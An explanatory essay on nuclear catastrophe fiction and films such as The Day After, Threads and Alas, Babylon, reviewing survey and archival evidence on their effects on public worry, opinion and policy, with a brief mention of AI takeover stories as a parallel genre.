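# Nuclear catastrophe stories and their documented effects on policy and public belief, with the comparison to AI takeover stories

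## The works, and what counts as an effect

Nuclear catastrophe stories are novels, films, broadcasts and works of reporting that show an audience what nuclear weapons do to people. The genre is older than the bomb, and *Nuclear Holocausts*, the literary scholar Brians's survey of such fiction in English, begins with Robert Cromie's 1895 novel *The Crack of Doom*. Most of the stories came after August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. During the Cold War, the world's arsenals grew to some 70,000 warheads by 1986, according to the news site Common Dreams.

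Few people alive in those decades had seen a nuclear weapon explode over a city. Everyone else had to rely on somebody's account, and journalists, activists and historians have credited several of these accounts with turning public opinion or changing a president's mind. Some of those claims rest on surveys and documents from the time, and others on little more than an anecdote. The same questions about influence and evidence now arise for AI takeover stories, which are detailed accounts, fictional or offered as forecasts, of AI systems taking control from humans against their wishes.

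### Ten works

Debates about the influence of nuclear catastrophe stories often return to the same few works, all fiction except *Hiroshima* and *The Fate of the Earth*.

- *Hiroshima* (1946): John Hersey's report for *The New Yorker* follows six survivors through the bombing and the days after it.
- *On the Beach* (novel 1957, film 1959): people in Australia wait for the radiation from a war that has already killed the Northern Hemisphere. Nevil Shute wrote the novel and Stanley Kramer directed the film.
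- *Fail-Safe* (novel 1962, film 1964): a technical fault sends American bombers to Moscow, and the president gives up New York to prevent a full war.
- *Dr. Strangelove* (1964): in Stanley Kubrick's satire a deranged American general orders an attack that sets off a Soviet "Doomsday Machine".
- *The War Game* (1965): Peter Watkins's drama for the BBC imitates a documentary about a nuclear attack on Britain.
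- *The Fate of the Earth* (1982): Jonathan Schell's book argues that nuclear war could end the human species.
- *WarGames* (1983): a teenager breaks into a military computer, takes its war program for a game and nearly starts a real war.
- *The Day After* (20 November 1983): a television film from the American network ABC shows families in Kansas and Missouri before, during and after an attack.
- *Threads* (1984): a BBC film follows two families in Sheffield through the attack and the years of collapse behind it.
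- *Letters from a Dead Man* (1986): in Konstantin Lopushansky's Soviet film a scientist in a shelter writes to a son who will never answer.

Catalogues sometimes date the same work a year apart. The film scholar Broderick (1993), in *Surviving Armageddon*, dates *Dr. Strangelove* to 1963 and both *Threads* and *Letters from a Dead Man* to 1985. The dates above mark first publication, release or broadcast, except for *The War Game*, which is dated to the year Watkins made it.

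Deterrence means preventing attack by keeping the ability to retaliate. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how Americans received *The Day After*, quotes the historian Paul Boyer's description of the aim as a retaliatory force "so powerful and so invulnerable that no nation would dare attack us". Any story in which nuclear missiles are launched therefore shows deterrence failing. Supporters of deterrence recognized this before *The Day After* had even aired. The president of the American Security Council, a pro-deterrence think tank, complained, "This movie says deterrence failed and that's a political statement."

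Fallout is the radioactive particles that fall after a nuclear explosion. A bomb that explodes near the ground sucks up earth and debris, radioactive material sticks to them, and the wind carries the mixture away from the target before it comes down. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls to about a tenth with each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is roughly a hundredth of its level at one hour. Many disputes over these stories are about how far dangerous amounts of fallout travel and how long people would have to shelter from it. According to Michigan Public (2020), the film of *On the Beach* opens with a newscaster reporting that scientists disagree about when the radiation will reach Australia. The plot needs fallout that is still deadly after it has crossed the equator.

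### Levels of effect

A documented effect is a change in belief, behaviour or policy that a survey, experiment or record made at the time links to a particular work. Belief and behaviour are broad terms, and much of the confusion about these stories comes from mistaking one kind of change for another, so it helps to separate seven levels of effect.

| Level | What changes | What could document it |
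|---|---|---|
| Salience | How much the subject is on people's minds | How often people say they think about nuclear war |
| Belief | What people take to be true, such as the odds of war or of surviving it | Estimates before and after the work |
| Feeling | Fear, grief, anger, numbness | Ratings of mood |
| Efficacy | A person's belief that his or her own action can make a difference | Answers about the use of voting or protesting |
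| Intention | What people say they will do | Stated plans to write, vote or join |
| Behaviour | What they do | Membership rolls, letters, donations |
| Policy | What a government decides | Minutes, directives, budgets |

A story's effects can move in opposite directions. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) measured several effects separately and found that efficacy fell after the film's broadcast while the intention to act rose. A single "impact" score would have hidden this difference.

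A change at one level also does not guarantee a change at the next. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) reports two studies of people who watched Al Gore's 2006 climate documentary, one of ordinary moviegoers and one of students. After the film, viewers knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned about the environment, and were more willing to cut their own emissions. A month later, however, the students' willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

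The evidence on that film is mixed. The Conversation's *Ten years on, how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark* mentions another study, which found that purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by 50% in the areas where the film was showing. Both results can be true, because few people buy offsets, and a handful of new buyers could produce a large percentage rise that a survey of students would never detect.

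Psychologists have measured the gap between intention and behaviour more generally. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments. Each randomly assigned people either to a treatment that raised their intention to do something or to a control group, then compared what the two groups did. In these experiments, the treatments raised intention by an average of 0.66 standard deviations relative to the control groups, and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

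One reason for the loss is that intention only partly determines behaviour. Howell, who studies climate films, points to the Theory of Planned Behavior, a standard model in psychology. It holds that attitudes, social norms and a person's sense of control together produce an intention, and that actual control also affects behaviour directly. A film can influence attitudes in two hours, but it can do much less about whether a tenant may insulate a rented house or whether a voter has a candidate who wants fewer warheads.

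The measured effect of a film can also depend on when viewers are surveyed. Howell conducted a three-stage survey of people who saw another climate film, *The Age of Stupid*. Their concern, motivation and sense of agency rose, but these gains were gone 10 to 14 weeks later. Some viewers had still changed their habits.

A work can also affect policy without any change in the public, if the right person happens to watch it. According to Common Dreams' *Picturing Armageddon*, Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* and asked his top general whether a break-in like the one in the film could happen, and a computer security directive followed fifteen months later.

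### Mobilising and misleading

To mobilise is to make people more willing to act on a danger, or to get a government to act. To mislead is to leave an audience with a false belief about the danger, its likelihood or its remedy. A story can do both, although its admirers tend to argue that it mobilised and its critics that it misled, as if the two claims conflicted.

The clearest measured case again comes from climate. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 Hollywood disaster film, the Atlantic currents shut down and a new ice age arrives almost at once. For *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned cinemagoers in Norwich, England, just before and just after they watched the film, and invited them to focus groups a month later. Viewers were more concerned about climate change after the film, and many felt strongly motivated to act. They also had trouble separating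 the science from the fiction, and thought extreme events from climate change less likely than they had before. It is hard to say how far that last shift was an error, because experts had no agreed estimate of the likelihood of an abrupt change like the one in the film. The viewers' confusion of fact with fiction is stronger evidence that the film misled them.

*An Inconvenient Truth*, by contrast, seems to have mobilised viewers without misleading them, at least on the point the study tested. Viewers knew more about the causes of warming and were more willing to do something about it. A hypothetical adventure film whose hero drives out of an irradiated city and is farming by the end could mislead without mobilising anyone, because a viewer who concluded that fallout is a minor, temporary problem would have a false belief and one less reason to act. A work can also do neither if it tells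 people accurately what they already know, which is roughly what Reagan said about *The Day After* two days after the broadcast.

Whether a story misled its audience depends on what they came to believe, which a list of its technical errors can't show. People can watch *Dr. Strangelove* without concluding that the Soviet Union had a Doomsday Machine. A film with no technical errors could still mislead viewers if they assumed its scenario was the likely one.

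### The attribution test

Effects on policy are the hardest to establish. Governments act for many reasons, and the people involved like a good story too. Truthdig's *From ‘Oppenheimer’ to ‘Repo Man’*, a guide to nuclear films, has *The Day After* shaking Reagan so badly that he gave his second term to reducing the nuclear threat; Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. Four questions help to sort out claims of this kind:

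1. Did the decision-maker see the work?
2. Does a record of the time link it to the decision?
3. Does the decision match what the work showed?
4. Would the decision have come anyway?

Suppose that in 1972 a novelist in a small country publishes a thriller in which the country's only early-warning radar mistakes the rising moon for a wave of missiles, and the government launches its own. Four months later the real defence minister orders a second radar, of a different design, for the opposite coast, and the newspapers credit the novel.

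The minister's diary shows that he finished the novel on holiday in August. The minutes of the October meeting at which he proposed the purchase quote him asking whether "the business in the novel" could happen here, so the link was recorded at the time. A 1992 memoir would be much weaker evidence, because by then he would have read the newspapers as well. The decision also fits the novel, which is about a false alarm from a single source, a problem that a second radar would remedy. If he had bought bombers instead, the novel might explain why he was alarmed but would hardly explain what he chose to buy.

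Then the air staff's files turn up. The officers had asked for a second radar in 1969 and 1971, and the treasury had refused both times. A neighbouring country had just bought one. The purchase would probably have happened within a few years anyway, so it is fair to say the novel brought it forward. That is a real effect, but much smaller than the one the newspapers reported. If the files had contained no earlier request, we could also credit the novel with the idea.

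A match between a work and a later decision is weaker evidence of an effect when the work shows horror but offers no remedy, because horror fits almost any policy. On the night *The Day After* aired, Secretary of State George Shultz said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that this view had been the basis of American policy for decades. Disarmament campaigners were using the same film to recruit, so later decisions by either side would match it.

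No one can fully establish whether a decision would have been made anyway, but trends help. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, the year before *The Day After* aired. Any claim that the film started or ended the fear must account for that date.

### The missing denominator

Even applying the test carefully to all ten works would not show how often nuclear stories change anything, because the works are not a random sample. They are the ones people remember, several of them because of their supposed influence. Calculating the rate would require counting all the attempts, and most of those are forgotten.

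The doctoral thesis *Nuclear shadows on silvered walls* counts almost six hundred films with images of nuclear weapons that reached American screens between 1945 and 1991. Common Dreams gives a looser count of roughly 1,000 nuclear-themed films to date. In print, the original bibliography of Paul Brians's *Nuclear Holocausts* summarised more than 800 fictional scenarios, and Brians has since added over 450 entries, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Brians, Paul*. No total is exact, because scholars have never agreed on what belongs in the category, as Mathis found in *Atomic cinema in America* when comparing their filmographies, but the order of magnitude is clear. Eight of the ten works are films or exist as films, and if all eight were among the six hundred, they would make up little more than 1% of them.

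Broderick's chart shows the range of the other works, with nearly 190 entries, about 120 of them set long after a nuclear war. It lists *Letters from a Dead Man* alongside *Mutant Hunt*, *Roller Blade* and *Hell Comes to Frogtown*. No one surveyed the audiences of those films, but they may still have had an effect, since a forgotten film may once have had a large audience. KQED observes that audiences always preferred giant ants and lizards to serious films such as *Fail Safe*. Without measurements, scholars have sometimes assumed an effect. Overpeck cites a study of early nuclear films whose author admits that it is "unclear" whether they worked as propaganda and then asserts that they "must have had an effect on the audience".

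A forgotten work can also have an effect through a famous one, which then tends to get the credit. Freelance journalist Nan Randall helped write a fictional account of a warhead exploding over St. Petersburg, Florida, which the *St. Petersburg Times* ran over four days in February 1979. Webb (2019), in *‘The Day After’*, suggests that the Arms Control Association, which brought her in, may therefore have played an early part in the 1983 film.

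Audiences also select themselves. A quasi-experiment in *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people with a stronger sense of control over political events were more likely to watch *The Day After*, and Howell's viewers of *The Age of Stupid* were already far more worried about the climate than the general public. Comparing people who watched a film with people who did not will therefore pick up differences that existed beforehand. Surveying the same people before and after a broadcast deals with part of this problem, but it cannot separate the effect of the film from that of the weeks of argument around it, which also reached people who did not watch.

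## What surveys found after The Day After was broadcast

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on Sunday, 20 November 1983. The film spends about an hour following people in and around Kansas City, Missouri, and Lawrence, Kansas, as they go to work and plan a wedding while news bulletins report a growing crisis in Germany. Then American missiles rise from silos in the fields, and viewers learn that the Soviet ones will take about half an hour to arrive. The attack lasts about three minutes. The remaining hour shows burns, radiation sickness and a university hospital with far more patients than it can treat. In the last scene, a dying surgeon finds a stranger camping in the ruins of his house and collapses in the man's arms. The filmmakers warn in a closing caption that a real attack would probably be worse.

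The film leaves open which side provoked the war, as Mel Friedman pointed out in *Television Quarterly* (1984). No character argues for or against nuclear weapons, and nobody in Kansas can stop the missiles. Viewers therefore saw the danger vividly but had to decide for themselves what anyone should do about it.

Overpeck gives the usual estimate of the audience, about 100 million. The film was on in 46% of all American homes with a television and 62% of the homes watching television at that hour (a rating of 46 and a share of 62). Adams, Crossen and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, give a more cautious figure of over 80 million. Forecasts had ranged from 30 to 80 million, and Overpeck attributes part of the larger-than-forecast audience to the weeks of argument before the broadcast.

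### What people expected of it

Much of that argument came from supporters and opponents of the nuclear freeze, the proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Freeze groups got advance copies and sent local organisers kits for running viewing parties, with discussion questions, and a manual for members whom radio stations might want to interview. Theo Brown of the antinuclear group Ground Zero proposed using the American flag at these events so that peace campaigning would look less unpatriotic. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes and more than 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. One campaigner told *The New York Times* that the network was in effect giving the cause $7 million worth of publicity.

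Conservatives objected to the film because they agreed that it would work as an advertisement. William Rusher, publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Congressman Henry Hyde, a Republican from Illinois, argued that television conveys emotion far better than the reasons for a policy, so viewers would get only "the fear side". David Gergen, the White House communications director, expected the film to leave many people feeling hopeless.

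The campaigners also worried about hopelessness, because people who have given up don't join anything. Doctors and teachers worried about viewers' health. Some psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and one group of education specialists wanted to keep children under 12 from seeing the film. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff to deal with the psychological effects.

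### Opinions on weapons barely moved

On the evening of the broadcast, Adams and colleagues telephoned random national samples of Americans before and after the film. Views on armaments, defence and nuclear war did not shift. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support, which the researchers described as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, political scientists' term for the boost a president tends to get in a crisis.

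Two other polls support the same conclusion. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze was the same before and after the broadcast. That poll may not be independent evidence, since Adams taught at the university and the poll could well be part of the same project. *Time* magazine reported a poll in which, after watching the film, more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

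Support for the president rose even though the film's director described it as calling him a liar. One possible reason is that viewers wanted above all to prevent what they had just seen and concluded that the government was already trying to. Secretary of State George Shultz told them so on ABC minutes after the film ended, and some of the people Adams's team reached late that evening may have heard him. The surveys can't confirm this explanation.

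Opinion on the freeze also had little room to move. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans told pollsters they supported one, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it. *The Day After* shows viewers what a warhead does to a farm in Kansas, but it gives them no information about whether the Soviets would cheat, which is what the doubters needed to be persuaded about.

Some viewers interpreted the film to fit what they already thought. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two politically active families, the Levys, who favoured deterrence, and the Bartons, who favoured the freeze. Both thought the film argued against deterrence. Gene Levy dismissed it as propaganda, while the Bartons welcomed it as a slap in the face to the complacent. Neither family could point to a scene that supported its view.

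Researchers who knew the literature on persuasion had little reason to be surprised by these results. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder recall in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) that American social scientists looked for evidence of propaganda's power in the 1940s and found people hard to persuade. Later studies repeatedly found that propaganda reinforces people's preferences and seldom changes them. In the paper's own experiments, however, edited newscasts changed which problems viewers considered important, and viewers then gave those problems more weight when they judged the president's performance.

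### Worry, mood and expectations did move

Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found considerable change. Nuclear war was more on people's minds, and their feelings about it were more passive. They rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and were less keen to survive one. Opinion polls had given a different impression, which the two researchers attributed to pollsters having asked mostly about government policy.

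Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had caused part of the change, and they called the film a "media event" in the title of their first report, in 1985. For *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), the political scientists Feldman and Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the film. They attributed more of the effect to press coverage and conversation than to the film itself. According to Overpeck's summary, they found little effect on policy views, but many viewers came to see nuclear war as a more important public concern.

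*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) uses *Time*'s regular national survey, which gives a rough idea of how much public worry changed. Interviewers asked people whether the possibility of nuclear war worried them a lot, a little or not at all. In June 1983, 51% said "a lot". The figure was 59% by late September, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% on 8 December, less than three weeks after the film. On this measure, the shooting down of the airliner seems to have increased worry far more than the film did.

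By contrast, when a December 1983 poll asked people to choose the country's top concern, 18% named a nuclear issue, twice the average for the year, while 52% named an economic one. People who already worried "a lot" in September could not report more worry on a three-point scale, but they could still start naming nuclear war as the top concern. The result would fit a rise in salience, although one poll with its own wording is weak evidence, and that autumn's diplomacy may have contributed as much to the rise as ABC's broadcast.

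Daniel and colleagues were among the few who measured mood directly. They gave 37 people standard questionnaires immediately before and after the film. Nineteen watched at a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. The average score for present anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale of 20 to 80. Depression scores rose by two thirds and hostility scores by more than half. Activists were no more affected than other viewers.

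Only 19 people returned the questionnaires that Daniel's team asked them to fill in three days later. Their anxiety had risen from 44 before the film to 56 after it, and was now 42. The distress was brief among those who replied, but the people who felt worst may have been the ones who did not. The researchers also compared their results with an older study, in which men's anxiety rose by 14 points after a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. Among men who watched *The Day After*, it rose by 11. The researchers suggested that workbench accidents might seem more real to people than the end of the world.

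### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the teams measured different kinds of effect. A person can think about nuclear war more often and feel worse about it without changing their opinion of the MX missile.

The timing of the first survey also affects how large a change researchers find. Suppose 30% of people often think about nuclear war in early November, two weeks of magazine covers and school meetings raise this to 42%, and the film raises it to 45%. A researcher who first surveys people on the evening of the broadcast will find a rise of 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance in most samples. One who starts two weeks earlier will find a rise of 15 points. Adams's team measured the effect of the evening, including the film and the debate after it. Schofield and Pavelchak also measured the effect of the two weeks before it, but even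 they started late, because national magazines had been writing about the film since October.

The same publicity undermines comparisons between people who watched the film and people who did not. Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, questioned 63 undergraduates before and after the film, and 316 students who had not seen it. The viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while the non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the publicity had set the non-viewers thinking about nuclear war without the images that made the viewers recoil from it. If they were right, part of the film's effect was to stop viewers from becoming more favourable too, which a before-and-after survey of viewers alone would have missed.

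People also chose whether to watch the film, and this self-selection can hide an effect as easily as create one. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found no effect of watching the film, but viewers had felt more in control of politics than non-viewers to begin with. If the film lowered that sense of control, as Schofield and Pavelchak's results suggest, viewers could have fallen to about the same level as non-viewers, and a comparison made only afterwards would show no effect.

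Some of the people the film might have affected most did not watch it. Friedman describes a friend who had recurring nightmares of nuclear war and kept a stock of Valium in case she ever had to spare her family a slow death. She skipped the film, telling him, "I've already seen it."

Finally, other nuclear news broke around the time of the broadcast. Three weeks before it, the astronomer Carl Sagan announced the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities darkens and freezes the earth. American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and on 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on those missiles. Any survey that compared early November with December would have captured the effects of these events along with any effect of the film. The political scientist Larry Bartels writes in *Messages Received* that in data tracking national opinion over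 time, it is usually impossible to separate the effects of the media from the effects of the events they report.

The table sets out the findings by level, with opinions on policy in a row of their own because the polls concentrated on them.

| Level | Change after the broadcast | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Rose | Schofield and Pavelchak; Feldman and Sigelman; one December poll in Powell | Other nuclear news in the same weeks |
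| Belief: odds of war | No consistent direction | *Time*'s poll found war seemed less likely; the polls in Powell show no clear change | Questions covered different periods, from "the next few years" to the indefinite future |
| Belief: chances of surviving | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak | Change also occurred in people who did not watch |
| Opinion on weapons policy | Unchanged, with some gain for Reagan | Adams and colleagues; George Washington University poll | First measurement came after weeks of publicity |
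| Feeling | Sharp distress, gone in three days; more passive feelings about nuclear war | Daniel and colleagues; Schofield and Pavelchak | Only 19 people in the three-day follow-up |
| Efficacy | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak | The Connecticut study found no effect of watching |
| Intention | Rose, especially among viewers | Schofield and Pavelchak | Stated plans only |
| Behaviour | Calls and vigils, but no new mass movement | Adams and colleagues; Overpeck | Organised groups produced much of the activity |

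### Concern and despair

The fall in efficacy and the rise in intention are the hardest pair of findings to reconcile. Diamond and Bachman (1986), whose work Powell relies on, help explain them, although their data are unrelated to the film. They analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and found that what people called "nuclear anxiety" was really two attitudes.

Nuclear concern is frequent worry about the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear despair is the belief that nuclear or biological annihilation is likely and that humanity will probably not survive. Among students, the two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics. Despairing students were less interested in government, distrusted political institutions and were more likely to feel worthless and cut off from their communities.

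On this account, fear of nuclear war can take the form of concern, which leads a viewer to worry more often and write to a senator, or despair, in which the viewer decides that nobody will survive and nothing can prevent nuclear war. Asking whether *The Day After* made people "more afraid" is therefore too crude, since the film could increase both in the same person. Schofield and Pavelchak's sample seems to have shown a similar mix, with viewers becoming more pessimistic about survival but more willing to act.

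Diamond and Bachman's correlations do not show that despair makes people give up on politics. A lonely teenager who has no faith in any institution may also conclude that the human race is finished, and a film would then have little to do with it. Polls of adults seldom ask about both parts of despair. Powell accurately treats the nearly two in five Americans who thought nuclear war likely in 1983 as showing one of its hallmarks, but many of them may have expected humanity to recover, and some presumably joined the freeze movement because they thought war was likely.

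A third group, perhaps the largest, neither despaired nor did much. In a *Newsweek* poll from autumn 1981, 18% said they often thought and worried about the chances of nuclear war, and another 47% said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds.

### Fear without a remedy

Steyaert's team had predicted that *The Day After* would make viewers less inclined to work against nuclear war, because it would frighten them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. In 1989, the media researchers Rubin and Cummings made a similar argument about television news, that repeating the horror of nuclear war was unlikely to mobilise the public without "clear, practical, uncomplicated actions".

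The claim is reasonable, and it is consistent with the fall in efficacy that Schofield and Pavelchak measured. But it implies that intention should also have fallen, and intention rose, most of all among those who had watched. The best evidence available for this film therefore contradicts the strong version of the claim, that frightening people without a remedy makes them passive.

Two things could explain why people believed less in their own influence but still planned to use it. The averages could reflect changes in different people, with some giving up while others decided to act. People also act for reasons other than expecting to succeed. Most voters know that one vote almost never decides an election, and someone who has just watched a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas may write to Congress because doing nothing feels wrong.

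Some viewers were also offered something to do about the nuclear threat, because freeze groups had spent months preparing for viewing parties in places such as church halls. ABC refused to air a commercial for a toll-free number, 800-NUCLEAR, during the film or in the 48 hours after it. In the discussion that followed the film, the presenter Ted Koppel twice asked Shultz what citizens could do. Shultz said they could support the president's policies, and when Koppel asked what else they could do, he avoided the question. People who watched alone and then went to bed were therefore left frightened with little idea of what to do, unlike those at viewing parties, but the published results do not separate the two groups.

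In an experiment, the second study by the Connecticut dissertation's author, people were given messages designed to frighten them, to strengthen their sense of efficacy or simply to inform them. The frightening messages increased activism among women and decreased it among men. If that holds generally, an average over a mixed audience could show no effect even though fear had made the women more active and the men less.

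Psychologists have since pooled many such experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear changed behaviour most when people also had a remedy they believed in. Without one, strong fear produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's belief in the remedy, and then measured behaviour. In these, the threat had an effect only when that belief was strong.

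The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), reached a less pessimistic conclusion. It combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals raised a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Messages worked better when they told people what they could do and when the audience included more women, which fits half of the Connecticut result. The other half does not fit, because the review found no conditions in which fear backfired.

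Together, the reviews support a weaker claim, that fear is more effective when paired with a remedy, and they disagree about what fear does without one. They also come mostly from health research, where the remedy is something a person can do alone, like quitting smoking. Preventing nuclear war in 1983 depended on millions of other people and two governments. Viewers' efficacy was therefore bound to be low whatever the film showed, so it is a little surprising that their intentions rose at all.

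### What people did

Experiments on intention in general show that a change in what people intend to do leads to a considerably smaller change in what they do, and the recorded behaviour after *The Day After* was modest. The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, mostly in favour of the film, or about one for every 100,000 viewers.

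The broadcast did not cause the panic that some had expected. Physicians for Social Responsibility had asked members to keep the next day free for distressed viewers, but the hotlines stayed largely quiet. "We anticipated a panic," said one operator in the Washington area, who thought that people had been thoughtful instead. Some viewers were distressed, including a ten-year-old girl, apparently watching alone, who called a Washington station, and a viewer in Houston who told a reporter about nearly passing out. Newspaper articles tended to open with people like these even when they went on to describe calm viewers.

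Campaigners got the gatherings they wanted, including a candlelight vigil in Lawrence that drew more than 500 people. The mayor offered the town as a site for disarmament talks between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, but nobody accepted. Physicians for Social Responsibility later wrote that more people seemed eager to learn about the issue and to help, but cited no research. Adams and colleagues had looked for this kind of response in messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new wave of activism.

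Overpeck concludes that the film motivated popular action, if not political change. The vigils support this, but many of the people who held them belonged to groups that were already organising before the broadcast, and the Senate had recently defeated a freeze resolution. Six months after the broadcast, *The New York Times* reported on discussions with high-school students from New York and the Chicago area. One senior, about to vote for the first time, said that the nuclear issue would be a major factor and that the film probably had something to do with it. Another student called the film a flop, saying he and his friends had talked about it for a few days and then got tired of the subject.

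## Did survival stories make nuclear war seem survivable?

After ABC broadcast *The Day After*, people rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war lower. Critics have said that some other stories have the opposite effect. In these, a small community survives the war, learns to feed itself and starts again. The standard example is *Alas, Babylon*, a 1959 novel by the American journalist Pat Frank.

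The charge holds only if many people read such stories, generalised from the town in the book to the whole country or to themselves, and became readier to accept a nuclear war because they believed people could survive it. Without that last step, the stories would be misleading but not very dangerous, since a reader can be too optimistic about life after a nuclear war and still badly want to avoid one.

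### Life in Fort Repose

Frank's hero, Randy Bragg, is a lawyer in the fictional town of Fort Repose, Florida, who drinks too much and has failed in politics. His brother, an Air Force colonel, warns him that war is coming and sends his wife and children to stay with Randy. Bombs then destroy Miami, Orlando and Washington, and Fort Repose is on its own. The survivors live on fish, oranges and sugar cane, and Randy becomes their leader.

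*The Light on the Horizon* (Abbott, 2006), a study of how American fiction imagines the destruction of cities, explains why so many of these stories are set in places like Fort Repose. Novelists need characters who survive the attack, so they destroy the cities in a distant flash and follow people in small towns, which Americans have long preferred to cities anyway. Readers therefore see a very unrepresentative sample of the population. If a war killed nine people in ten and a novel followed one of the survivors, every sentence in it could be accurate, but readers who judged the odds by the characters would still greatly overestimate the chance of survival.

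Several characters also benefit from the war. Kelber (2025), in *Apocalyptic Misanthropy and the 'Fall' of Modernity*, points to Randy, who feels leaner and better than he did before it, and to the town librarian, who finds it strange that it took a holocaust to make her life worth living. The critic Bartter, quoted in Science Fiction Ruminations' *Short Story Reviews* (2023), argued that fiction has traditionally presented atomic war "both as obvious disaster and as secret salvation".

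The people who die in Fort Repose tend to die because of some failing of their own. Hotel guests who can't accept what has happened die in a fire they cause through ignorance. A greedy politician is killed by radioactive gold and jewellery he collected to sell. A reader who considers himself sensible and hard-working could easily conclude that he would survive.

Fallout largely misses the town, whereas real fallout would harm careful and careless people alike. Brians found that the main characters of other nuclear war fiction also nearly always avoid radiation, and that even the more thoughtful science fiction seldom describes radiation sickness. One exception is Judith Merril's *Shadow on the Hearth* (1950), in which a small girl falls ill and her family has to watch.

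Brians calls *Alas, Babylon* "amazingly understated". The critic Jeffrey Porter, whom Kelber cites, noted that Frank shows no refugee camps full of dying people, no charred corpses and no despair. But the diabetic mother of Randy's future wife does die for lack of insulin. At the end, a government team tells Fort Repose that it has more food than most other surviving places, so an attentive reader learns that the town was lucky. The Rambles review *Pat Frank, Alas, Babylon* calls the novel unrealistic about a full-scale war but "all too realistic" about a small one that ended quickly.

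The missing casualties resemble a gap in how the public imagined nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. In both 1954 and 1982, people asked to describe a nuclear war talked more about ruined buildings than about injured people, while survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human misery. Novels could have contributed to that gap, but so could newspaper photographs of mushroom clouds.

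### Who read it, and what else they read

*Alas, Babylon* sold extremely well, and many American high schools made it required reading during the Cold War, according to the critic Richard Schwartz, whose findings Kelber reports. Schwartz compared it with three other mainstream novels of the 1950s and judged that it had the most impact on American culture. The school lists matter because they brought the book to teenagers who had not chosen it. But sales and school lists measure only exposure, and students who read a novel in class also hear their teacher and classmates argue with it.

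The book may also have sold well because readers already wanted what it offered. Porter describes a nation whose "hunger for reassurance" was at its peak in those years. If he is right, some buyers were looking for a hopeful story, and the novel's success partly reflects optimism that existed before it.

The other famous novels were much bleaker. Brians names only three books about a nuclear war or its immediate aftermath that clearly became best-sellers: *Alas, Babylon*; *On the Beach*, in which everyone dies; and *Warday* (1984), in which even a limited war destroys the United States as a nation. Less famous books were mostly bleak too. Almost every writer who described the period just after the attack imagined a quick collapse into barbarism, and visions of a better world usually appear in stories set much later. In Helen Clarkson's *The Last Day*, published in the same year as *Alas,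 Babylon*, a similar group of ordinary people on an island off New England die of radiation sickness one by one, the children first.

Brians worried instead that most of this fiction leaves readers in despair, because ordinary people in it almost never do anything effective to prevent a war. He inferred this from the books, much as other critics infer that the fiction gives readers false comfort.

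### Philip Wylie and civil defence

In *Tomorrow!* (1954), the American novelist Philip Wylie openly argued for civil defence, meaning the warnings, shelters, training and rescue services that are supposed to protect civilians in an attack. Time wrote that his heroes and heroines were "clamoring for an increase in Civil Defense".

Wylie did have a link to the government programme. He dedicated the book to the men and women of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, and Brians credits his work on civil defence for the technical quality of the attack scenes. A later review, Time's *High Jinks in Hell*, says he had been "some kind of consultant" to the programme. This evidence establishes his sympathy and inside knowledge, but not that the agency commissioned the novel, paid for it or used it to persuade anyone.

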